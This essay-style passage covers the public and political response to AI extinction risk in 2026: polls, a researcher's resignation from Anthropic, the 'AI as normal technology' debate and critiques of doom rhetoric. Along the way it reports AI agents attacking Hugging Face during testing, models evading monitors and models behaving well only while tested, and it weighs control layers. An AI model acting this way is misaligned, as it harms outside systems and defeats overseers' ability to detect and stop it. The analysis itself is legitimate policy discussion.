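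How strongly voters feel about a bill might affect how a legislator votes on it. In a Data for Progress poll of more than 1,300 likely voters, reported by Common Dreams, 68 percent supported the bill by Sanders and Casar to pause AI and 25 percent opposed it. Suppose a district of 100,000 voters divides the same way and, purely for illustration, that 3 percent of the supporters and 12 percent of the opponents would change their vote over the bill. The legislator would lose 2,040 votes by opposing it and 3,000 by supporting it. The minority would get its way because it cares more, and lobbying and donations could strengthen it further.

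Voters who care about the risk have no obvious party to vote for. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67 percent of adults disapprove of how President Trump handles AI, but few think either party is better at it. Many people also like using AI. In the Yahoo poll, 85 percent of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, and one person giving them up would not noticeably slow the AI race.

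Public concern can turn into action more easily over data centres than over extinction, because residents know which building they object to and a local council can often refuse it. The risk of extinction is not tied to a particular site or public hearing. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, cites a count of at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026.

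Opinion could change quickly after a disaster. Lakshya Jain, who runs The Argument's polling, compares AI to abortion in the United States. Polls showed beforehand that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular, but he thinks they did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans once it happened. People who want a halt to AI development can take only limited comfort from this comparison, because they fear that nobody may recover from the first real disaster. They have more reason for hope if smaller incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, can also change minds.

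### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

On 8 September 2026, Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in a thread on X. He had spent three years working on the first stage of model training, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".

The researcher who quit Anthropic made narrower claims than many headlines suggested. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of competition, but he did not call it fake. He also did not think private companies should decide alone whether to build advanced AI systems. He told Axios in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that he had not seen Anthropic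 compromise safety to outlast its rivals, but he feared that it would have to do so later.

He left Anthropic after only four months, two months before he would have received any shares, so he had nothing to gain from raising its value. He still owned shares in OpenAI. Because he stayed so briefly, he had also seen less of Anthropic than many of his colleagues.

Several of those colleagues backed him. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and gave his own estimate of the risk. Samuel Marks leads Anthropic's research on overseeing AI systems more capable than their overseers. He said that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction and that more senior employees are generally more concerned (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*). Joe Benton, another safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Alex Turner, who proved the theorem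 on power-seeking and left Google DeepMind in June, also said Coxon was right. Even Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*).

The warnings confirmed that people inside the companies are afraid, which is different from saying that the companies behave irresponsibly. Hubinger was milder than Coxon about the companies' conduct, saying that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. The warnings also included no evidence that outsiders could check. Axios called them "impossible to validate or appraise" but thought Congress should know about them.

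### Why this warning spread

By 13 September the thread had 169 million views. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, in which he complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", got 6.1 million. Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, in which he warned that "the world is in peril", got about 1 million in two days. A view means only that the post appeared on a screen, and one person can account for several, so the figures don't show how many people read or believed the warnings.

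One possible reason for the difference is that insiders confirmed the warning. Readers could have dismissed a 27-year-old's resignation as a personal grievance, but that became harder once the head of alignment research had publicly agreed with him. However, the thread was already spreading when Hubinger replied, so the attention may have partly prompted his support. The employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier" had drawn much less attention in July, but it requested tools, which is much less striking than a colleague's remark that AI could kill everyone.

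Lichtenberg puts more weight on timing. Hardly anyone was campaigning against data centres when Leike resigned, and public opinion was only just turning against them when Sharma resigned. By September 2026, 64 percent of Americans thought building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, 77 percent worried about higher electricity prices, and polls found at least 71 percent opposed to a data centre in their area. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes toward AI itself had also worsened after two years of improvement, especially among young adults.

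People who already distrust AI companies are likely to share an insider's accusation against them, even if their grievance, such as a high electricity bill, gives them no reason to believe in extinction. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent said they had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. This explanation fits the difference in response to Coxon and Leike better than the difference in response to Coxon and Sharma, who resigned only seven months earlier. The Hugging Face attack, which became public in between, may help explain the latter difference.

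Lichtenberg's third explanation is an *availability cascade*, a term from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. If they keep hearing a claim, it seems more plausible, so more of them repeat it, and others hear it more often. The process can start almost by accident, for instance when a few popular accounts share a post early on.

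A simple model of a related process, the *information cascade*, shows how sensible people can produce misleading agreement. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each of 1,000 people has private evidence that is correct two times in three. They state their opinions in turn, each having heard all the earlier ones, and rely on their own evidence when the other evidence is evenly balanced.

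1. The first two people each follow their own evidence.
2. If they agree, the third should join them even if her own evidence points the other way, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one.
3. The fourth knows that the third would have agreed in any case, so he learns nothing from her and joins the first two as well. So does everyone after him.
4. If the first two disagree, their evidence cancels out and the next two people start afresh.

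Both people in a given pair are right with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 and wrong with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, so the crowd ends up wrong one time in five. Its near-unanimous opinion is no more reliable than the agreement of two people, whereas a majority of 1,000 people who had judged separately would almost certainly be right.

The three explanations can all be true. A hostile public makes a cascade easier to start, and confirmation from insiders gives people a better reason to join it. Nobody can use a single event to measure how much each one contributed.

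### Why reach is not evidence

In Kuran and Sunstein's account, cascades can spread true claims as well as false ones, so a cascade does not show that Coxon was wrong. But the number of views would support his claim only if true warnings tended to spread much further than false ones, and nothing about X guarantees that they do. Hinton, who was far better known, had warned of catastrophe in 2023, and the danger did not grow in proportion to the number of people who later heard about it.

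The statements by Coxon's colleagues are better evidence about the risk than the number of views, because the colleagues can see models that the public can't. But their statements aren't independent of each other. People at one company talk to each other, read the same internal reports and may have joined because they already had the same fears. Their agreement is therefore stronger evidence of what Anthropic's safety researchers believe than of whether AI will kill everyone.

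### The political response

Politicians from both American parties responded within days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were rules and mandatory safeguards, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Trump continued to oppose a slowdown because he thought it would give China an advantage.

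Coxon probably deserves only limited credit for this. Sanders and Casar announced their bill the week before he resigned. Data for Progress published its poll on the bill the day after his resignation, so he probably had little effect on the 68 percent support it found. The 63 percent in the Common Dreams headline is ten points above the Yahoo figure of a year earlier, but the two polls may not have asked the same question.

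His warning did give politicians a line to quote. William Lawrence, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Michigan, had won his party's nomination partly by opposing data centres. He repeated the line about gambling with our lives and called for a pause on both data centres and new AI models, connecting a distant fear to a local concern that already moved voters.

The episode does not seem to have changed how most Americans expect AI to affect their own lives. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53 percent expected it to do more harm than good in their lives, about the same share as in March.

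## The case that AI is a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, is still the most developed alternative to the fear of superintelligence. In it, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can stay in charge of AI without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. They consider AI important, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too.

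The phrase "AI is normal technology" covers three claims:

- As a description, it means that today's AI is a tool, and that comparing it to a human mind tells us little about its effects on society.
- As a prediction, it means that AI will transform the economy over decades, while people and organisations keep control and more and more jobs consist of supervising AI.
- As a prescription, it means that governments should help society withstand harm and recover from it, and should not restrict who can develop powerful AI.

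The journalist Derek Thompson agrees that AI is changing the labour market slowly, but he thinks its dangers justify extraordinary government action.

Narayanan and Kapoor also limit their prediction to a world with far more advanced AI than today's, and do not try to predict what comes after it. They argue that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for factories but not for computers. Some of the systems that MIRI fears may belong to that later period, and the essay is less reassuring about those.

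### From a new model to a changed economy

A new AI method affects the economy only after several slower steps. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference give an example of each step and a way to measure it.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of a method | Large language models | Benchmark tests |
| Products | An AI code editor | Trials of how much it helps workers |
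| Early use | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics |

A high test score is evidence only about the first stage. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10 percent on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, and a lawyer also has to judge which argument will persuade a particular court.

The spread of electricity through factories shows how long the later stages can take:

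1. Engineers invented practical dynamos and motors, and Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882.
2. Manufacturers turned these into products that a factory could buy.
3. Early users typically replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. They gained little.
4. Later, factories gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work instead of around a shaft, so they rebuilt their factories as production lines. They also had to hire and train people differently, because workers now made more decisions themselves.

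The economist Paul David found that the benefits of electrification took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity statistics. In O'Reilly's account of the normal-technology framework, adaptation is the slowest stage because whole industries, and sometimes laws, have to change.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan see the same pattern in AI. By August 2024, 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but it was used in only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies AI made those hours about 25 percent more productive.

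Adoption is slower still where mistakes can do serious harm. A tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis. After such failures, hospitals have good reason to test the next tool slowly.

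This is a strong argument against sudden mass unemployment, although some of its evidence is now outdated. In 2025 Kapoor and Narayanan thought AI's effect on real software engineering was modest. AI now writes most of Google DeepMind's production code, but there has been no significant speed-up there, which fits their view.

Slow adoption is much less reassuring about an AI takeover. An AI company can use a new model for its own research on the day it finishes training, so the caution of hospitals and factories would hardly slow recursive self-improvement. Criminals don't have to wait for those institutions to adapt either. Kapoor and Narayanan accept the point about criminals and make a separate argument about safety.

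### Power and defences outside the model

Kapoor and Narayanan think that people who fear superintelligence should focus on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, rather than intelligence. Our brains have changed little since prehistoric times, but we can now alter the planet's climate because we have better knowledge and tools. They see AI as another such tool and deny that it can be more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people working with AI.

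Kapoor and Narayanan describe two steps by which AI could escape control. Greater capability would give it more power, and it would then use that power against people's interests. Those who fear superintelligence tend to doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they try to ensure that a powerful AI would act in people's interests. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather prevent the first step by limiting what AI systems are allowed to do, however capable they become. For example, a bank could let an AI prepare payments but require a person to approve any above €10,000. This works only if that person has the time and knowledge to refuse, which Kulveit and colleagues fear people will lose.

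Many defences can also sit outside the model. A request for a persuasive email often looks the same whether the email is for marketing or fraud. Email filters, secure browsers and trained employees can stop the fraud whether a person or an AI wrote the message. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is trying to buy part of a dangerous virus. Kapoor and Narayanan expect such measures to protect against misaligned AI as well as against criminals.

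Kapoor and Narayanan also expect companies to discover dangerous goals early. Suppose a robot is told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owner would switch it off and have it redesigned long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. This process would miss a model that behaves well only during testing, as a reward-seeking model might. Kapoor and Narayanan consider such deception an important engineering problem, but they expect that better AI will also help people detect it.

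"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a *speculative* risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. Its example is the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 had about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 until astronomers measured its path more precisely. But astronomers could settle the question years before any impact, while a test of whether a superintelligence would seize power might come too late.

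### Why they prefer resilience to a halt

*Resilience* is a society's ability to withstand and adapt to harm. A hospital with good backups can recover from an attack by a criminal, a foreign government or a misaligned AI, so they are worth having whichever view of AI is right. Kapoor and Narayanan contrast this with *nonproliferation*, which tries to limit who can obtain powerful AI. That might contain a superintelligence, but fewer people would control AI. If AI is a normal technology, the main dangers come from people using it for their own ends, and concentrated power would worsen inequality, surveillance and the decline of democracy.

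*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls an intervention extraordinary if it restricts people because of harm that has not yet happened, burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government. The essay argues that the more of these features a measure has, the better its justification must be.

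People who see AI as a normal technology expect extraordinary measures against it to be burdensome and achieve little. Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military force, although bomb-makers need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Proponents of this view think AI would be harder to contain because its basic techniques are public and rivals can match the best models within months. To enforce effective limits, governments would have to license models, restrict those that anyone can download, and perhaps control where researchers may work. Every advance would create pressure for further restrictions.

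Kapoor and Narayanan also point to the 1990s, when the US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that it always be able to read encrypted messages, and investigated a programmer for releasing such software. Court rulings and later government decisions reversed most of this, and encryption now protects online banking. They add that programs that find security holes have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them, but defenders have used them to repair their own systems. They admit that such transitions can be painful, as when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites in the early years of the internet.

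Some of these arguments apply poorly to a halt. Inspectors can track chips more easily than ideas, although tracking chips does little about models that people have already copied. If a misaligned AI causes the harm, the company that built it bears some responsibility. A ban that Congress passed after a public debate would not bypass normal government. But it would restrict people because of a harm that has not happened, so advocates would still have to show that the danger is serious enough to justify the ban.

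Resilience is also hard to put into practice, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge. It requires many agencies, companies and local authorities to work together, and they think the US government is bad at organising this. And it helps only if people can recover, so good backups are little use against an AI that has taken permanent control.

### The strongest reply

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the essay's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible, and that control can make AI safe enough without alignment. It also objects to labelling a risk speculative and then giving it low priority.

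Other critics accept that the economy may adapt slowly but deny that this makes AI normal. The pace of adoption reflects how quickly institutions change, so it isn't evidence of what AI will be able to do once they have adapted. Unlike earlier technologies, which gave human minds better tools, AI can do some of the thinking itself. If it could eventually do nearly all mental and physical work, electricity would be a poor guide to its effects, even if both took 40 years to spread.

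Chess is a good test of the claim that AI cannot be more intelligent than people working with AI. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted teams of people and computers. For some years these teams beat computers playing alone, but by about 2013 the human partner added nothing. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that people should now defer to the machine in chess, but they attribute this to the slowness of human thought, which they say rarely matters elsewhere. AI has since solved mathematical problems that people had worked on for decades, and it seems unlikely that those people failed only because they thought too slowly.

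The critics are right that the comparison with electricity can't rule out something new, but this doesn't mean AI will take control. A machine that is better than people at mathematics still needs access to money, computers and factories. Not everyone who rejects the label "normal technology" fears superintelligence. Future of Life Institute's *Why AI Is Not a Normal Technology* presents the forecaster Peter Wildeford's view that AI is neither a bubble nor normal. The writer Audrey Watters rejects the label in a series of critical talks about AI in education (Watters 2026, *Refusing "Normal Technology"*).

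### What changed in September 2026

Six days after Coxon resigned, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, revised their view of safety. They made three concessions:

- They had paid too little attention to the dangers of developing and testing AI, as opposed to releasing it.
- They had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.
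- They had underestimated how uneven AI's abilities are, and therefore how quickly it could become good at hacking.

The concession about development and testing is the most important. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) had argued, as a core part of their thesis, that benefits and risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. If a model can do harm before anyone buys it, cautious customers can't prevent that harm.

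They still think the attack was mainly a failure of security, and that known methods of control would have prevented it. *Control* means limiting and watching what an AI does in case its goals are bad, for example by running it in a sealed environment with a monitor that can stop it. They don't consider control a solved problem, and they want more research on controlling capable agents, usable tools based on that research, and changes within companies so that people use the tools. They would also make companies liable for what their agents do, and propose standards for how companies govern themselves as a way to "pace the frontier".

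*Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (The News International, 2026) lists four layers of protection: alignment, control, defences elsewhere in society, and plans for recovery. It predicts that extra money for control will achieve more than extra money for alignment. Suppose alignment, control and outside defences each stop 90 percent of dangerous acts. If they fail independently, only one act in 1,000 gets past all three. But if 5 percent of the acts come from a system capable enough to defeat every layer, at least 50 in 1,000 do. The case for layers therefore depends on whether greater capability weakens them all at once. The AI Security Institute's findings on models that evade monitors are a reason for concern.

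Kapoor and Narayanan think the events of the summer also supported part of their view. They had expected dangerous behaviour to appear gradually, and the agents became notorious while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. This is fair but incomplete, since OpenAI took far longer to react than the robot's owner in their paperclip example.

### Two predictions that can fail

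In 2025 Kapoor and Narayanan predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think such events involve so much chance that the best human forecasters are already close to the limit of accuracy. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

AI has improved quickly at forecasting. On ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with people, the typical member of the public fell from second place to 22nd in the year to October 2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, and one ranked above them on questions from prediction markets. The institute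 had last questioned superforecasters in 2024, so it estimated how they would have done since.

Another comparison, on the forecasting site Metaculus, still slightly favours people. Scott Alexander, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), estimates that the best AI systems scored about 31 in July and leading professionals 36. At the recent rate of 0.9 points a month, AI would catch up in about six months. In that spring's Metaculus Cup, people took the top two places and an AI came third. One start-up founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million by betting on events, but this doesn't show that the AI has better judgement than a trained person, because software can search hundreds of markets every week for badly priced bets.

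The prediction therefore still stands, though only just. AI could match the best people without refuting it, but a clear lead would refute it. Alexander, who generally disagrees with Kapoor and Narayanan, considers this a great test and expects a decisive answer by about July 2028. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026) predicts no extraordinary gains but doesn't rule out further ordinary ones.

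*Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (2026) argues that even a lasting tie would support the normal-technology view less than Alexander suggests. Nobody can correctly predict the roll of a fair die more than one time in six on average, but that doesn't limit how well an AI can write software or design a virus.

The evidence on persuasion is less clear. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI succeeded against champion debaters, which is evidence against the general idea that people are near the limit of persuasion. Speed and length explain much of that success, but a real campaign would have no reason to slow its AI down. The experiments did not directly test the prediction, because changing your mind about a policy or giving money to charity isn't necessarily against your interests.

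### Newport's narrower halt

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, also doubts that current methods will lead to superintelligence, but he wants companies to stop some of their work now. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he responds to the statements by Coxon's colleagues in September 2026 and argues that the danger comes from one narrow kind of AI agent, not from AI in general.

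An agent, he explains, is an ordinary program that asks a language model what to do next, carries out the answer, records the result and asks again. Millions of programmers use such agents safely. OpenAI examined tens of millions of records of coding agents and found no high-severity incidents. The agents behind the summer's attacks differed in four ways:

1. They had tools and information for hacking.
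2. Their developers had removed the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests.
3. Few or no checks limited which actions the program would carry out.
4. They ran for long periods, sometimes days, without supervision, and their programming told them never to give up.

Newport argues that "you don't need superintelligence to create a super amount of harm", and he wants companies to stop making this kind of agent more powerful. He thinks they would lose almost no revenue, because customers rarely need such a combination, and he suspects they continue for ideological reasons. He supports a boycott of Anthropic and OpenAI, and suggests that Congress might act next.

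OpenAI's tests support his distinction, since attacks were far rarer when the model ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and software. But the boundary is harder to draw than he suggests. Customers want agents that can work alone for a long time, even if they don't want hacking tools. Companies also test models without safeguards to learn what criminals might do with them, and would know less about the danger if they stopped. Other people could still build such agents from models that anyone can download.

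Newport's proposal is much narrower than MIRI's but goes further than Kapoor and Narayanan's in one respect. They would let companies develop more capable agents under better control, while he would stop work on a dangerous kind altogether. Someone who puts the risk of extinction near zero can consistently support either policy, because a broken hospital network or power grid would be bad enough to justify it.

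### What would count for or against the view

Slow economic change alone won't settle the dispute. Many people who fear an AI takeover also expect institutions to adapt slowly, and Kulveit and colleagues describe a disaster that could take decades.

| What to watch | If AI is a normal technology | If the fear of losing control is right |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of elections and wars | AI levels off near the best human teams | AI goes well beyond them |
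| AI companies that automate their research | Experiments and outside limits keep progress gradual | Progress accelerates and stays fast |
| Agents under the best known controls | Serious incidents stay rare as agents improve | Better agents escape more often |
| Dangerous behaviour | People notice it while the harm is small | A capable system hides it until people can't stop it |

Faster research would be weaker evidence against the view than a failure of control. Kapoor and Narayanan say their framework would survive AI that improves itself, because many limits on its power lie outside the system. That argument would not hold if agents regularly got past those limits. The last row, a long period without serious incidents, is the hardest to use as evidence because it could mean either that AI is under control or that a capable system is hiding its aims.

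Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that evidence will ever fully reconcile the two camps, so they look for policies that both can support, such as transparency, outside audits and legal protection for safety researchers. As of May 2026, they had seen no concrete action on these policies from the US federal government.

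## The charge that talk of extinction serves hype and ideology

Kapoor and Narayanan think people who fear extinction are wrong about what AI will do. Other critics ask who benefits from the fear. They say warnings of extinction advertise AI, invite rules that protect the largest companies, express an ideology about humanity's future, or distract people from the harm AI already does.

Most of these charges could be true even if AI is extremely dangerous. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) write that the heads of AI companies may be trying to fool everyone and that AI may also kill everyone.

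A speaker's motive affects how strongly a warning counts as evidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the danger is real, and that an executive would warn of a real danger 80 percent of the time. If the executive would warn only 40 percent of the time when there was no danger, the warning should raise the estimate to 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.36), or about 18 percent. If fear is so good for business that the executive would warn just as often either way, the estimate should stay at 10 percent. It should not fall, because a selfish motive for warning people is not evidence that they are safe.

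### Warnings as advertising

A company that says its product could end the world is also saying that the product is enormously powerful. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that such talk justifies "astronomical valuations" for companies that have not yet shown they can support themselves. Ordinary business measures may seem irrelevant if a company is building humanity's last invention. O'Sullivan adds that the people who warn most loudly are building the systems they warn about.

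The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make a related charge in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. They see "boosters", who expect AI to bring paradise, and "doomers", who expect it to bring catastrophe, as two sides of the same coin. According to Eye magazine, they think doomers add to the hype by exaggerating the industry's importance. Doomers could do this without meaning to. MIRI, for example, has no AI product to sell, but its account of AI's power might persuade an investor to buy shares in an AI company.

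Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found no evidence that talk of extinction causes hype or investment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear of extinction. One of the seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, so he too has an interest in the answer.

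Some investors even think the warnings are bad for business. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* that in August 2026 Gavin Baker blamed Amodei for turning the public against AI, which has fed opposition to data centres, and urged him to present a more positive image. Amodei replied that the real problem was a lack of trust, and that AI companies had not yet delivered the benefits they promised. Curi (2026) reports in *Washington's message to AI execs* that by October people in Washington saw AI leaders as a growing political liability.

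This counts against the advertising charge, but the same warning could attract engineers and venture capital while repelling people who live near a planned data centre. Researchers could test the charge directly by giving investors the same facts about a company, with and without a warning of extinction, and asking what they would pay for its shares. Messages showing that executives planned their warnings as marketing would be even better evidence.

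### Rules that large companies can afford

*Regulatory capture* happens when an industry gains control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

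Sacks repeated the charge against Amodei's plan of November 2026. He argues that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of such rules, but that these costs would be too high for the many small custom models that businesses now use (VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). The economics is sound, because an audit costing $5 million a year would take half the revenue of a company that earns $10 million, but less than 0.01 percent of the $65 billion a year that Anthropic was on course to earn in August.

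Amodei answers that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and give smaller ones an advantage. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or cover only the most capable models. An exemption for companies with less than, say, $500 million in revenue would spare the small company in the example. But the more models a rule exempts, the less protection it gives, and safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and alter.

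Kahn adds that regulation need not destroy competition. Restaurants must follow rules on food safety and labour, and San Francisco still has more than 3,000 of them. But building advanced AI, unlike opening a restaurant, takes billions of dollars' worth of chips. That cost may concentrate the AI industry whatever the rules are, as Amodei himself expects.

The charge of regulatory capture fits licences and audits better than it fits a halt, which would stop the leading companies from building the systems they are racing to build. But a halt could also shield those companies from new competitors for years, if they kept selling their existing models while the law prevented newcomers from training equally good ones. Anyone who proposes a halt should therefore say who may sell the existing models, and on what terms.

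In September Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was to agree not to build it, but that they should stop asking for an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He would instead rely on product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products do (Constantin 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). From 9 December 2026 the European Union is extending product liability to standalone software, whose makers can be liable even if they were not careless.

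Liability gives companies a good reason to prevent ordinary accidents. It works much less well for the largest ones, because a company can't pay more than it owns, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. Someone who thinks the risk of extinction is negligible can reasonably prefer liability to approval before release, but liability alone isn't enough for someone who puts the risk at 10 percent.

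Sacks has also been less sure of Anthropic's motives than his slogan suggests. In March he allowed that ideology, rather than a wish to shut out competitors, might explain its policy (MRC Free Speech America (2026)). But Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reports that after Coxon resigned, Sacks suggested the resignation was "orchestrated". Payments or messages between Coxon and any supposed organisers could support that claim. Coxon gave up shares by leaving, which counts against a simple financial motive. Sacks has interests of his own as a venture capitalist, so it makes more sense to judge each proposed rule by whom it would restrain. Noah (2026) takes roughly this approach in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calling it foolish to say that AI needs no regulation but opposing letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it.

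### An ideology about humanity's future

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the pursuit of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, to a group of related movements. They call the group TESCREAL, after the initials of its seven members:

- *Transhumanism* aims to improve radically on the human body and mind through technology.
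- *Extropianism* was the first organised transhumanist movement, and became prominent in the early 1990s.
- *Singularitarianism* emphasises an intelligence explosion.
- *Cosmism* looks forward to colonising space and re-engineering the universe.
- *Rationalism* tries to make people think more clearly.
- *Effective altruism* tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort.
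- *Longtermism* gives great weight to the distant future and the people who may live in it.

In a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday, Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI go back to Anglo-American eugenics. Early twentieth-century eugenicists wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. Torres says in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that some of them went on to ask why people should stop at improving humans rather than create a superior species. Gebru and Torres think discriminatory attitudes remain widespread among people building AGI, and that talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps them avoid accountability.

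Torres, who belonged to the longtermist movement for years, thinks that "doomers" such as Yudkowsky and the "accelerationists" who want faster progress hope for much the same future, in which people live for ever, become digital and settle space. In Torres's view, the two groups disagree mainly about how likely AGI is to kill everyone first. MIRI's position fits this view, since it wants humanity to build smarter-than-human AI eventually.

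But if people with the same ideology can think extinction very likely or very unlikely, the ideology can't by itself explain why some of them fear it. The two sides must disagree about something else, such as how training shapes a model's goals, and researchers can study that question without sharing anyone's hopes for the future. The fear also extends well beyond these movements. For example, Steve Bannon, who is not a transhumanist, signed the October 2025 statement against superintelligence.

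Ideology matters more when people decide what to do about a very small risk. Gebru recalls hearing, more than ten years earlier, that AI had to be the top priority even if the chance of a hostile superintelligence was minute, because so many people might live in the future. This argument depends heavily on longtermism. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent doesn't need longtermism to justify acting on it, since the deaths of everyone now alive would be terrible on almost any moral view.

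Money may also affect which fears receive attention. O'Sullivan argues that superintelligence became a prominent subject because effective altruists paid for research on AI safety and encouraged supporters to take jobs in government, not because experts broadly agreed that it was urgent. Such funding can produce many papers about one danger and few about another. That is a good reason to read the papers critically and to fund researchers who disagree with them, but not to assume that the papers' conclusions are false.

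### Attention to present harms

In *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction*, an article for Scientific American, Hanna and Bender argue that research and policy should focus on how to avoid using this technology to hurt people. Their book *The AI Con* describes "AI" products in health care, education and policing that are already unreliable and unjust. O'Sullivan adds that handheld devices in Amazon warehouses direct workers' movements and monitor their bathroom breaks, and that content moderators watch recordings of child abuse for low pay so that AI can learn to recognise such recordings.

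The distraction charge is right only if talk of extinction draws attention away from AI's present harms. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found no consistent effect of this kind on readers. Fears of extinction had not come to dominate AI research by 2024 either, since few researchers in the London survey named them as their main worry.

O'Sullivan's evidence about governments is better. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned civil rights and labour, but placed its strongest requirements on developers of the largest models. Britain set up a taskforce on extreme risks. O'Sullivan acknowledges, however, that the EU's AI Act regulates present harms.

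These examples show where officials directed their efforts, but not whether, without the fear of extinction, they would have protected warehouse workers or done nothing. President Trump revoked the whole executive order in January 2025, including its provisions on civil rights, so opponents of regulation defeated both kinds of protection. Stronger evidence for the distraction charge would be a bill on workplace surveillance that legislators dropped to make time for one on superintelligence, or research money that a funder moved from surveillance to superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues point out that extra money for AI could pay for work on both subjects.

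### "Superhuman" and "inevitable"

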